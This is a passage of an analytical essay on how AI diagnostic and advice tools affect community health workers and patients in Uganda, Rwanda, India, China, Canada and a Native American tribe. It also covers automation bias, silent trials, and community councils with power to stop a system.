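Penda's clinical officers trained for three years and work in clinics with laboratories. In many poor places, the person who has to judge AI advice is a community health worker, who often has neither that training nor a laboratory. Community health workers in India get two to four weeks of training, according to Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), who studied women doing this work in Rajasthan. But a community health worker lives near her patients and may know things about them that a doctor might not think to ask about. She also answers to a programme that decides what she must record and how much, if anything, she is paid.

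### A silent run in Uganda

In 2026 Uganda's Ministry of Health piloted an AI system with Village Health Teams, the country's community health workers, in the districts of Mpigi, Moyo, Buikwe and Lira. When someone has a fever, the worker puts a drop of the patient's blood on a rapid test, which shows a line if it detects malaria. HealthPulse AI, a program from the nonprofit Audere, interprets a photograph of the test. Medic (2025), a nonprofit whose software runs Uganda's electronic community health records, announced the project with support from the Gates Foundation. Medic hoped the project would reduce reporting errors, speed up treatment and improve the tracking of fevers in children.

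For the first four months the AI interpreted each case, but the workers couldn't see its answer, iAfrica reports. The reason for hiding it is easiest to see with a little algebra. Suppose a worker's own reading would match the AI's in a share a of cases. When it wouldn't, suppose she gives up her reading and adopts the AI's with probability d. If she can see the AI's answer, the two will match in a share of cases equal to

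A = a + (1 − a)d

A programme that shows the answer from the first day learns only A. If A is 95%, the workers may agree with the AI 90% of the time and give way in half of the remaining cases. Or they may agree only 70% of the time and give way in five disagreements out of six. In a silent run d is zero, so the programme measures a directly. Once it has shown workers the answers and measured A, it can calculate how much they defer, as long as the workers and the cases haven't changed much in between:

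d = (A − a) / (1 − a)

A workshop after the first phase found very high agreement, and the ministry and its partners welcomed the result. But iAfrica notes that nobody has published the agreement rate, the number of cases or the sample size, so outsiders have no value for *a*. The workshop also found that users were growing more confident in the AI, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the Village Health Teams had not yet seen any of its readings.

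In the second phase, planned for three months, the workers see the AI's reading alongside their own. Neither the ministry nor its partners seem to have published any results from it.

### Two readers can be wrong together

iAfrica treats the first phase as having dealt with the question of accuracy. A high agreement rate can't do that by itself, because two readers who agree may both be wrong. Settling it takes a third reading from someone more reliable.

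In a 2023 study in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda, research staff photographed malaria tests after health workers had read them, and a trained panel judged the photographs. AI software called HealthPulse also read the photographs, but neither the health workers nor the panel saw its results, according to *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting*. *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence-based electronic reader* (2025) reports that HealthPulse matched the panel on 96.8% of 106,877 photographs. In Uganda, the results that health workers wrote in the register matched the panel on 90.9% of 37,137 tests, according to *Characteristics of healthcare workers and health facilities associated with inaccurate recording*.

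These workers were staff at health facilities, and Village Health Teams may do better or worse. The AI's figure also covers all four countries. Still, the two rates give a rough idea of what an agreement rate would mean. The table shows 1,000 tests, first if the AI's errors are unrelated to the worker's, and then if the worker is also wrong on half of the tests the AI gets wrong.

| Out of 1,000 tests | Unrelated errors | Half of the AI's errors shared |
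|---|---|---|
| Both right | 880 | 893 |
| Only the AI right | 88 | 75 |
| Only the worker right | 29 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 16 |
| Agreement | 88% | 91% |

Agreement is higher in the last column only because the two readers now make more of the same mistakes, which neither will catch. Neither reader has become more accurate.

In practice, health workers and AI are likely to make some of the same errors. *Comparison of visual and automated Deki Reader interpretation* explains that when a patient has few parasites in the blood, the line on the test can be faint and hard for a person to see. A faint line also cut HealthPulse's odds of recognising a positive test by 98%. HealthPulse recognised fewer than 1% of the photographs that the panel considered impossible to interpret.

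On these figures, a worker who always adopted the AI's reading would be right more often than one who relied on her own, so deference isn't always a fault. But she would discard 16 to 29 correct readings in every 1,000, and many of those would probably be readings of faint lines on the tests of people who do have malaria. It would make more sense for her to accept the AI's reading of a clear photograph and repeat the test when she sees a line the AI has missed.

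The health workers recorded 2,698 negative or invalid tests as positive, about one in six of all such tests in Uganda, but only about 700 positive tests as negative. Simple misreading might have produced a more even split. Some staff may have recorded a positive result because they were convinced that the patient had malaria, or because they needed a reason to hand out the medicine. An AI reading won't change the mind of a health worker who has read the test correctly and decided to ignore it.

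### Failures outside the model

Much of what went wrong in the Ugandan pilot was unrelated to the AI. Workers did fewer tests than expected, supplies ran short, devices performed poorly, connections dropped and supervision had gaps.

These failures also limit what an agreement rate can show, because it includes only cases where the worker had a kit, took a photograph and managed to send it. A child who went home untested because the kits had run out doesn't count as a disagreement between the worker and the AI. If supplies and signal are worst in the remotest villages, the rate mostly describes the villages that have both. The ministry could ask workers about the other villages, since they know when the kits ran out and which families they sent away. A weekly count of patients they couldn't test would take little effort to collect, and the ministry would probably learn more about missed malaria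 from it than from a slightly more precise accuracy figure.

Simpler improvements may help as much as the AI. Buikwe, one of the four districts, had already tried a Luganda translation of the English-language electronic health system. Ssali reports in *Translation of the electronic Community Health Information System* that the translation made Village Health Teams better at assessing patients for malaria.

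### Physicians who received wrong advice

Experiments with doctors give some idea of what might happen in the second phase. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

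Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

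The trial is good evidence that a course and a free choice don't protect doctors from bad advice. It can't show whether they would have done better without the AI, because every participant was offered advice. Let h be the number of points that right advice adds to a doctor's unaided score, and l the number that wrong advice takes away. On a case with a planted error, the two groups differ by h + l. Only half of the cases had errors, so if the whole 14-point gap came from those, h + l is about 28. A tool that is wrong in a share e of cases helps on average if

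(1 − e)h > el, or e < h / (h + l)

If right advice adds 7 points, the tool is worth having as long as it is wrong less than 25% of the time. If right advice adds only 1.4 points, the limit is 5%. The trial would have measured how much right advice adds if it had included a third group working without the tool.

Doctors with less experience seem to defer more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Community health workers have far less training than radiologists, but a line on a malaria test is also much easier to read than a mammogram, so it would be a mistake to apply these figures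 to them. The closest evidence comes from the Nigerian health workers, who were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to follow.

One promising way to reduce deference to the AI is for Uganda's app to make the worker record her own reading before it shows the AI's. A researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. This order would also leave a record of every change of mind, and a panel could check the photographs to see whether those changes were for the better.

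The other remedy is to warn people which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a coloured rating averaged from the assessments of three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. If one model misreads faint lines, others might misread them too and rate its advice favourably.

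### Rwandan questions and the doctors who graded the answers

Language models can advise on much more than a malaria test. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts what they would want to know from a clinician. The workers sent 7,143 voice recordings in Kinyarwanda, describing a typical patient, what the worker had done and what the worker was unsure about. Six nurses rejected 1,534 of the recordings because they were inaudible, didn't follow the set format or left out details a clinician would need.

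Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the remaining questions until they had passed a target of 5,000, and five language models answered the same questions. Six senior doctors then graded the answers to a random sample of questions, of which 506 remained after the researchers removed those the graders couldn't agree on. The doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Most of the criteria came from Google's evaluation of Med-PaLM 2, such as medical consensus, missing information and possible harm. The researchers added or adapted two, on local context and demographic bias, after consulting local stakeholders.

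All five models scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini-2 averaged 4.49, which was 0.83 points more than the general practitioners, and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, by 0.15 points, though one of the five couldn't produce usable answers in Kinyarwanda at all. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, while a general practitioner's cost $5.43. Today's models are considerably stronger than these.

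It is less clear that the models' answers would be more useful to a health worker. The general practitioners scored poorly on missing information (3.38) and well on avoiding irrelevant content (4.02), and Rutunda and colleagues think the graders favoured the models' fuller, more structured answers. The practitioners had each written about 270 answers at a fixed price per answer, which gave them a reason to be brief. A worker treating a feverish child may also prefer three sentences to a page. The workers could have judged this better than the senior doctors, but their part in the study ended once they had sent their questions.

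The questions were also tidier than real ones. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses the same collection, describes them as simulated requests. The nurses had removed questions that lacked important details. In real use, those questions may be the most dangerous, because a model might guess the missing details instead of asking for them as a nurse would. Tests with real patients have been less encouraging. After the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues concluded that language-model support for frontline health workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

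A study in Rwanda should help to show whether community health workers or a language model make better referral decisions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record 800 consultations by about 100 workers and give the transcripts to a model, which recommends whether each patient should go to a health centre. The recommendation plays no part in the patient's care. Panels of Rwandan general practitioners then judge both the worker's decision and the model's. Unlike an agreement rate, these judgements can show which decision was right when the two differ. The panels rely on the transcripts for the main result, so they may miss what the worker could see, but a second analysis also takes account of how the patient was doing 5 or 14 days later. The researchers expected results in late 2025, but these don't seem to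 be public yet.

Once such a service is running, someone has to keep checking it. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, having experts check every answer would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its graders. They conclude that human checking is unsustainable in the long run and call for automated evaluation. But not every answer needs to be checked. Checking a random one in a hundred would cost about $130,000 a year and still cover well over 100,000 answers. Health workers could flag others that seemed wrong or impossible to follow, if the programme paid them for their time.

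### A client who says no

Sehgal and colleagues studied how health workers advise clients, a part of the job that is harder to grade. India has more than a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, women who advise families in their own villages on matters such as vaccination, pregnancy and contraception. The researchers met 20 ASHAs, with between 7 and 21 years in the role, in 12 villages in southern Rajasthan. Each session began with an unannounced phone call in which a member of a partner nonprofit, following a script, posed as a client seeking family planning advice and raised a set of worries. The researchers then interviewed the ASHA and had her briefly try a chatbot that plays a client so that ASHAs can practise.

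The ASHAs often left the caller's worries unanswered. When she raised a social or money problem, many went back to the health risks, told her she was mistaken, promised unspecified help or listed contraceptive methods without explaining them. Fewer replies addressed the worry, asked permission before involving her family or left the decision to her. Sehgal and colleagues cite a separate study of 146 ASHAs in Bihar, who knew very well that family pressure leads women to reject advice but still tended to respond with more health facts.

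Twenty workers, all recruited through one nonprofit, are too few to represent a million ASHAs. A call from a stranger also lacks the trust that an ASHA builds over repeated visits. Sehgal and colleagues' more important contribution is their standard for judging the conversations, which counts an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome. By that standard, an ASHA hasn't failed if a woman understands her options and decides against contraception or puts it off.

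This standard matters in India because of its history of coercive population control, and because ASHAs are paid for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up. An AI system trained on the programme's records could easily learn the opposite standard. If the records count only the women who accepted a method, the system will treat each refusal as a failure and recommend whatever gets women to give in. An ASHA who followed its advice would earn more, and the programme's figures would improve.

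The standard fits contraception well because the decision is about the woman's own body, but it fits vaccination less well because a parent's refusal leaves a child unprotected. Even then, an ASHA should be able to record that she explained the vaccine properly and the mother refused, without the software marking her down.

Several ASHAs suggested using the chatbot in ways its designers hadn't intended, such as playing its voice to a client's relatives or asking it for medical information. A worker who has argued with the same mother-in-law for years might welcome the chatbot's support. But the client could then face pressure to make the same choice from her family, her health worker and the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues recommend keeping the AI for rehearsal, and having it describe what the ASHA did in a conversation instead of telling her what she should have said.

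The study's methods raise a question about consent, because the workers learned only after the calls that the caller was acting and that they had been recorded. An ethics board approved this, and there was a good reason for it, since people behave differently when they know they are being tested. It is still uncomfortable in a study that defends informed refusal. Letting each worker delete her recording once she knows about it would meet most of the objection, though the study would lose a few calls.

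### Unpaid work and surveillance

The ASHAs weren't paid for taking part, on the advice of the partner nonprofit, which covered their mobile data costs. The Rwandan workers weren't paid for their time either, but Rutunda and colleagues covered their travel to the training and gave them smartphones. They paid everyone else per item: about $0.48 to a nurse for checking a question, $1.13 to a linguist and $9.17 to a doctor for grading. Paying the health workers the nurses' rate for all 7,143 questions would have cost about $3,400. The full collection now belongs to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government body, and researchers who want it must offer fair value in return. That may benefit the country, but it doesn't compensate the health workers who spent three weeks recording.

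An essay published by ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, argues that health workers who distrust AI are being perfectly rational, and don't simply need better training, as is usually assumed. According to the essay, the tools add unpaid work and let officials watch the workers, and pilots tend to disappear when the money runs out. The essay adds that Uganda declared a moratorium on mobile health pilots in 2012 for this reason.

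The essay's figures on pay are less reliable than they look. It credits the Community Health Impact Coalition, which campaigns for health workers' pay, with the finding that only 14% of community health workers in Africa have a salary. It also cites a letter in *The Lancet Global Health* for an estimate that up to 85% have none. The two figures are nearly equivalent, since 14% with a salary leaves 86% without one, and they may well share a source. Many workers without a salary are still paid, through a stipend or, like the ASHAs, a fee per task. The general point still holds for stipends, because if a stipend doesn't rise with the workload, whoever assigns a new task pays nothing extra for it.

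The claim that AI adds work is plausible but mostly untested. According to the essay, no published study has measured how much time these tools take overall. Research projects do add work. In the Rwandan silent run, the worker must explain the study, obtain written consent, record the visit, give the patient a questionnaire and complete an extra follow-up form for anyone who hasn't recovered by day five. A finished product might save time by replacing paperwork. In India, AI tools now help with tuberculosis screening and checks on newborns, and CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) describes fitting them into the routines of already stretched workers as a condition for expanding their use. Timing a few dozen home visits with and without the tool would show whether it adds or saves time.

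The worry about surveillance is better supported. Rwanda has used HealthPulse too, and Jhpiego, a health nonprofit, explains that the app allows the worker's recorded reading to be compared with the AI's. In a statement on Business Wire, Audere's chief executive called the app a quality assurance tool that would give the ministry insight into how rapid tests are used and how to support frontline workers. A supervisor could use the comparison to find workers who need more training or a better lamp, or to decide whom to drop.

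A silent run makes this more delicate because it hides the AI's readings from the workers but not necessarily from their managers. If the errors are unrelated, as in the first column of the table, a worker is right in about a quarter of her disagreements with the AI. If managers counted every disagreement against her, she would soon learn to record what she expected the AI to see, which is also the risk with Penda's ranking of clinicians. A ministry could prevent this by promising before the run starts that nobody will use individual results for discipline or pay, and by showing each worker her own disagreements and the panel's verdict afterwards.

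The essay also describes research in rural Uttar Pradesh in which health workers trusted AI diagnosis almost unconditionally. Asked what they would do if an app gave a wrong diagnosis, 12 said they would keep rechecking with the same app. This does not necessarily undermine the essay's argument, because a worker can believe everything the app shows her about a patient and still be wary of what it sends to her supervisor. A programme should want workers to question the app's diagnoses more than they do now, but it can earn their trust about the data sent to supervisors only by changing what it does with that data.

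Some workers may also gain respect from using AI. Achilles Katamba of Makerere University, who presented a tuberculosis chatbot for Ugandan Village Health Teams, told allAfrica (*Uganda Deploys Ai Tools to Boost Community Tuberculosis Screening*) that instant access to accurate information had improved how communities see and trust the teams. This is a project member's impression and not a measurement, but if it is right, that respect could matter a good deal to workers who get little else from the job.

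### Speaking for neighbours

Programmes often rely on the community health worker to speak for her village, partly because she is easy to invite to a meeting. This is reasonable on many subjects, because she knows when the kits ran out, which path floods in the rainy season and who can't afford the bus to the health centre, and she shares many of these problems. Callers at ARMMAN learned about bereaved families only by telephoning them, but a worker living on the same street would probably have known within a day.

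A community health worker is a much worse guide to problems that people hide from their neighbours. The Rwandan workers' questions may reflect this. Of the 5,609 that the nurses accepted, 1,133 concerned malaria, but only 215 concerned adolescent and sexual health and 72 gender-based violence. Malaria may just come up more often, but a girl who wants contraception may also avoid a health worker who knows her mother, and a woman whose husband beats her may avoid one who is his cousin. If developers test an AI system only on workers' questions, they will barely have tested it on these problems, and the workers may not notice the gap.

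A community health worker's pay can put her interests in conflict with her neighbours'. An ASHA (a community health worker in India) who receives a payment for each sterilisation client can't speak impartially for women who don't want the operation, however much she likes them. The programme can remove this conflict by paying her the same for a counselling visit whatever the woman decides. Until it does, someone with no stake in the answer should ask the women what they want.

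A community health worker's employer may keep her quiet even when her interests and her neighbours' coincide. The head of Rwanda's community health programme recommended the workers whom the researchers recruited, and a nonprofit that supports ASHAs found the participants in Rajasthan. It is hard to refuse a request from the person who runs the programme, and harder still to tell that person's guests that the new app is useless, though recruiting this way is efficient and the participants may have been glad to help. It is also hard for workers to criticise the app at a feedback workshop that the ministry and its partners attend with them.

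A worker can speak more freely if she reports to someone who doesn't control her stipend, and if the programme publishes the complaints it receives and how it responded. Her neighbours should be able to complain without going through her, since some complaints may be about her. In Uganda, for instance, a mother might say that the worker sent her son home because she trusted the app, which had missed his malaria. The worker may not know that he got worse, and if she does, she has an obvious reason to leave it out of her report.

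## Communities as co-designers and decision-makers

A Ugandan mother can complain that an app missed her son's malaria, but she has no say in whether her village uses the app or how accurate it must be. Some projects give the people they serve a larger role. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks such roles on eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials hold meetings to win residents over or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), residents may learn about a plan and comment on it, but they can't make anyone act on their comments. Residents share or make decisions only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

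In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues point out that machine learning already depends on unpaid participation that people barely notice, as when a website makes visitors label pictures to prove they are human. They warn that developers can also extract people's time and knowledge through workshops, then advertise the product as inclusive without having given anyone influence over it, which they call "participation-washing". The way to detect it is to ask what changed because people took part, and what they could have stopped.

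### A workshop in Peel

Peel, a region of Ontario near Toronto, has a high rate of type 2 diabetes, particularly among its South Asian, Arab, African and Hispanic residents. Researchers used the province's health records to build one model that predicts who will develop the disease and another that predicts complications. They won a grant to put both models to use, partly through a dashboard showing risk across the population. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-minute workshop in May 2024 on how the project should involve local people.

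Thirty people attended. Six were patients or caregivers, two came from community organisations, four were health care providers, three were public health leaders, and the other 15 worked for the project or its funder.

Participants wanted the project to work through people residents already trusted, and to report failures as well as successes. They asked for shared leadership with written responsibilities, regular checks for unintended harm, and a firm commitment to act on any harm found. They also suggested one standing arrangement for the whole region, so that each new project wouldn't have to start again.

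The researchers drew ten principles of engagement from six papers and asked participants to rank their top six. The group first set aside education and early engagement because it thought the other principles covered them. Participants then voted, and power-sharing and empowerment did not make the top six. The result may not reflect what patients wanted, because at least eight of the 23 voters must have come from the project team or its funder.

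Abejirinde and colleagues report no change to either model and acknowledge that patients had no part in choosing the problem or building the models. They rate the workshop as "involve" and "collaborate" on a five-level scale that runs from informing people to empowering them, because participants decided which principles to put first. That rating fits the discussion about principles, but for the models the workshop was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it came too late to affect their design.

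Calling this extraction would be harsh, since patients and community representatives each received a C$150 gift card and the team plans a community advisory group. That group could still influence a lot, including who sees the dashboard and whether a high-risk neighbourhood gets a new clinic or only a worse reputation. The team should tell members before they join whether they can delay the launch.

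### A chatbot designed with patients in China

Patients had much more influence on P&P Care, a Chinese chatbot for primary care that runs on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began by having 12 patients, eight caregivers and 16 health workers in Beijing try three existing health chatbots. Researchers then used the chatbots as if they had trouble reading, while community members played the researchers and said what a good consultation should achieve.

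Eight of the 12 patients cared more about managing an illness over the years than about treating a single episode. One wanted to know "how I could live with the disease in my remaining life". Community members also proposed two of the criteria for judging the chatbot: whether a conversation lasted about as long as the patient expected, and whether it was concise.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| People didn't know how to start, steer or end a conversation | Video lessons of 30 seconds or less, which users can watch in any order |
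| In a Beijing pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing | Speech-to-text |
| In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten people completed a consultation | Offline functions, longer time limits and lower data use |

The Beijing participants probably couldn't have predicted the last problem, which the team found when it tested the chatbot with 50 patients in ten other provinces. Adding more people to the Beijing workshops would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing in those provinces.

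The randomised trial took place in March 2025 in urban and rural communities across 11 provinces. The analysis included 2,113 people, 59% of them rural. Everyone consulted the co-designed chatbot, but 1,060 people had the video lessons first and 1,053 did not. Assessors read the conversations without knowing which group each person was in, and scored each person's awareness of their own health needs out of five. The average was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without them. The lessons also improved the scores for all five measures of consultation quality, including completeness and empathy.

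The groups rated their own awareness almost the same (3.79 and 3.72), so the lessons may have taught people to express their needs better without making them feel better informed. Rural participants gained less than urban ones (0.53 points compared with 0.73), although doctors are scarcer in the countryside. The trial didn't track anyone's health afterwards. Li and colleagues report that every response was safe and free of invented facts, but nobody can tell from a transcript whether a patient misunderstood the advice or couldn't afford to follow it.

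The trial tests the lessons. It can't show whether co-design made the chatbot better, because both groups used the same co-designed chatbot. Li and colleagues also compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine service, and the chatbot scored higher. But patients weren't randomly assigned to these services, and the assessors could easily tell which conversations came from the chatbot. Some of the scoring criteria also came from the same process that shaped the chatbot. In 39% of the clinic visits, the clinician physically examined the patient, which a chatbot can't do.

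A related trial comes closer to testing co-design. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave some patients at two hospitals in western China a co-designed chatbot before they saw a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had the chatbot and 4.41 for those who didn't, and patients with the chatbot found communication easier. This is good evidence for the chatbot, but the comparison group had no chatbot, so the benefit may have had little to do with co-design.

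Before the trial, the team had also trained a copy of the co-designed model further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. In tests with 300 simulated patients, the copy's diagnoses scored 2.47 out of five, against 4.67 for the original, and in 30% of cases it failed to give a diagnosis when one was needed. Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design works better than passively collecting local data. Because both versions began with the co-designed model, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that further training on hurried consultations made that model worse. The result is still a useful warning to developers who count recordings of patients as participation, because the recordings show how clinics treat people, including the shortcuts, but not how patients would like to be treated.

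To isolate the effect of co-design, several teams would need to build chatbots from the same model with the same time and money. Half would work with patients and half only with clinicians and engineers. Researchers would then randomly assign patients to the finished chatbots. One team of each kind wouldn't be enough, because one might have better engineers. This would be expensive, but a smaller study could give both kinds of team an existing chatbot to improve, then measure how many people in places like rural Sichuan can complete a consultation.

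People can help design a system without controlling it. Couture, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Population Health*, surveyed 21 citizens and experts and sorted their suggestions for involving citizens into four increasingly demanding kinds: information, consultation, decision-making and design. The order makes sense as a measure of effort, but Arnstein would put decision-making last. P&P Care's participants did demanding work and voted on the content of the lessons, but Li and colleagues don't describe any power to block the launch. Researchers who want the trial's data must apply to the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, not to the communities.

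### A tribal government and a suicide-risk model

In 2023, American Indian and Alaska Native people had a suicide rate of 23.8 per 100,000, compared with 14.1 for the United States as a whole, according to *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*. The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona responded to a cluster of suicides among its young people long before it used AI. In 2002, it passed a resolution setting up a programme called Celebrating Life, according to *Protocol for the economic evaluation of paraprofessional-led case management*.

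The law requires everyone who lives or works on the reservation to report suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths, as well as self-injury and high-risk use of alcohol or drugs. Apache case managers then visit the person the report is about. Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, credit the programme with helping to reduce suicide deaths by 38% and attempts by 57%.

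As referrals grew, the case managers couldn't reach everyone quickly, especially because some homes on the reservation have no address. They prioritised people who had attempted suicide, then those who had injured themselves, then those with suicidal thoughts. This order reflects recent events rather than each person's risk over the coming year. In 2017 the Tribe and Johns Hopkins University, its long-standing research partner, began work on a model to estimate that risk.

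*Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science* (Haroz, Goklish and colleagues, 2026) describes community control over work on a model that predicts suicide attempts. Community members obtained a tribal resolution to support the analysis of local data, and the Tribe reviewed and approved papers about the work before publication. The model was trained on ten years of those data and had an 87% chance of ranking a person who went on to attempt suicide above one who didn't. Using past attempts alone gave 57%, little better than chance.

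The Tribe has substantial power, whoever holds legal title to the records. The data are collected under tribal law, the Tribe has a say in who analyses them and what is published, and Apache staff visit the people they describe. This places the Tribe close to citizen control on Arnstein's ladder, a position it reached because it is a government. The mothers in ARMMAN's calling programme, by contrast, have no legislature that could require Google to seek permission.

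Control of the follow-up matters as much as control of the data, because a risk score helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2021, Haroz and colleagues reported interviews with nine case managers and supervisors, from the Apache programme and two sites in the Navajo Nation, about how to use the model. The interviewees thought of people as either high or low risk, so the designers replaced a percentage with a flag. The flag appears at the end of a visit, and staff review flagged cases every two weeks. Programme leaders also made wellness checks, which had been optional, mandatory for anyone at high risk.

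The designers also had to decide how high a risk should trigger the flag. Let p be a person's chance of attempting suicide in the next year, L the harm of failing to flag someone who will, and F the harm of flagging someone who won't. Flagging is worthwhile if

pL > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + L)

If missing someone is nine times as bad as a needless flag, the threshold for flagging should be 10%. The case managers preferred a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, because they expected to spot many of the missed people themselves. This is coherent, because if they would catch half of those people anyway, a missed flag is effectively only 4.5 times as bad as a needless one, and the threshold rises to about 18%. But the interviews give some reason to doubt that they would catch so many, since some case managers took openness about suicidal feelings as a sign of high risk, while others thought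 denial was more worrying.

The case managers asked to see exactly how the model reached each result so that they could compare it with what they knew about the person, but the data system couldn't provide this. All nine worked for Johns Hopkins, which may have made it harder for them to criticise the project.

The study included no interviews with people who had been reported to the programme. Someone who has survived a suicide attempt might prefer more false alarms, or might dread another visit from a neighbour. It is unclear from the study whether someone who is flagged can refuse the mandatory checks. Some people might also hide suicidal thoughts from a friend who is legally obliged to report them. The Tribe has the authority to pass such a law, but the members most affected by a system can have very little power over it even when their community has a great deal.

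In a later study of 400 people, more care reached those at highest risk, and the team reported in 2026 that using the model helped to reduce suicidal behaviour among them. The team describes this as a prognostic study, a design better suited to checking predictions than to proving that the flags prevented harm.

The project, now called Native-RISE, is expanding into the Indian Health Service, a federal agency that serves more than 2.2 million people. Local testing matters here because existing models vary in how well they work for American Indian patients. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models on 16,835 American Indian patients. One scored 0.81 on the same measure of ranking, while the other scored 0.68, hardly better than ordinary screening at 0.66.

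Hswen, Naslund and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Y*, reviewed six projects against a ten-point ethical checklist and judged Native-RISE satisfactory on nine points, with accessibility unknown. Emily Haroz, who leads the project's published research, is the entry's named author, so the entry is less independent than it looks. It reports that the expanded system will run on local servers behind the health facilities' firewalls, and that data will leave only for a clinical trial under a research protocol. Twice a year, community advisers and local staff will help interpret the model's performance and decide when to adjust it. The checklist does not cover whether a community can switch a system off, which will matter more as the model moves from a tribal programme to a federal agency.

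### Councils with the power to stop a system

Most patients have no tribal government to act for them. Irfan and Sirvent propose standing councils in hospitals and health ministries, with seats for people who face the greatest risks from AI, such as disabled people, migrants and patients without insurance. A system would need a council's approval before its pilot and again before wider use. The council could set minimum standards for accuracy and fairness, limit what patients pay as a result of the AI's advice, and require contracts to fund repairs and allow outside audits. It could also suspend or retire a system that crossed a predefined threshold of harm. This would be delegated power on Arnstein's ladder. The proposal is short and leaves many practical details open.

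The proposed lottery would draw from people nominated by community organisations. A hospital could still skew it by choosing which organisations may nominate, so it should publish the list and let others apply to join. A council also needs some members who belong to no organisation. For ARMMAN's calling programme, these might include a bereaved parent and a woman whose husband keeps the phone. Clinics could invite such people into the lottery directly.

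Irfan and Sirvent don't say who should pay the members' stipends. At Peel's rate of C$150 a day, 12 members meeting monthly would cost C$21,600 a year, not counting childcare, interpreters or staff. A ministry could afford that, but it is a lot for a rural clinic, which would do better to share a regional council. If a hospital or an AI company paid directly, it could cut the budget after a decision it disliked. It would be safer to add a fixed charge to every AI contract, paid in advance into a fund that neither the buyer nor the seller controls.

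The proposal also has no procedure for resolving disputes with clinicians. Suppose a council in Nairobi decided that an AI system's suggestions could add at most two dollars to a patient's bill, and clinicians objected that this would rule out a test for a dangerous infection. The clinicians would have a better idea of how many infections they would miss, but the council would better understand how an unexpected bill affects a family. Technical experts would normally have no vote under the proposal, so the council could overrule the clinicians.

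Some people would resist giving lay members that much authority. In Couture and colleagues' survey, eight of the 21 respondents thought citizens' views mattered less than those of population health specialists, and none thought they mattered more. The panel was small and unusually well educated, so its answers are a poor guide to public opinion. But the clinicians should at least be able to put their estimate in writing and get a public answer. If the two sides still disagreed, an outside body such as a national ethics committee could decide by a fixed date.

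Until then, the limit should apply to the software, not the consultation, so a clinician could still offer the test to a patient who wanted it. Letting either side block a system permanently would, like a panel's one-flag rule, stop more harm but also lose more useful advice.

Besides a vote to stop a system, the council would need regular data, a contract that obliges the company to comply, a named person who can turn the software off, and a way to carry on without it. ARMMAN could go back to calling mothers in rotation, and the Apache case managers could return to their old order of priority, though someone would have to keep visiting the people already flagged. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, the council has little real power to stop the system. It should therefore ask for a fallback plan before approving anything.

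Thresholds for suspending a system also need care, because a random sample can mislead by chance. Suppose a council will suspend a system if it finds harm in at least five of 100 randomly chosen cases. A system that harms 3% of people would fail a single check about 18% of the time, while one that harms 8% would pass about 9% of the time. If the council drew a fresh sample every month, the safer system would have a 91% chance of failing at least once in a year. The council could require a second sample before a long suspension, but it would need a statistician to explain why the first might be misleading.

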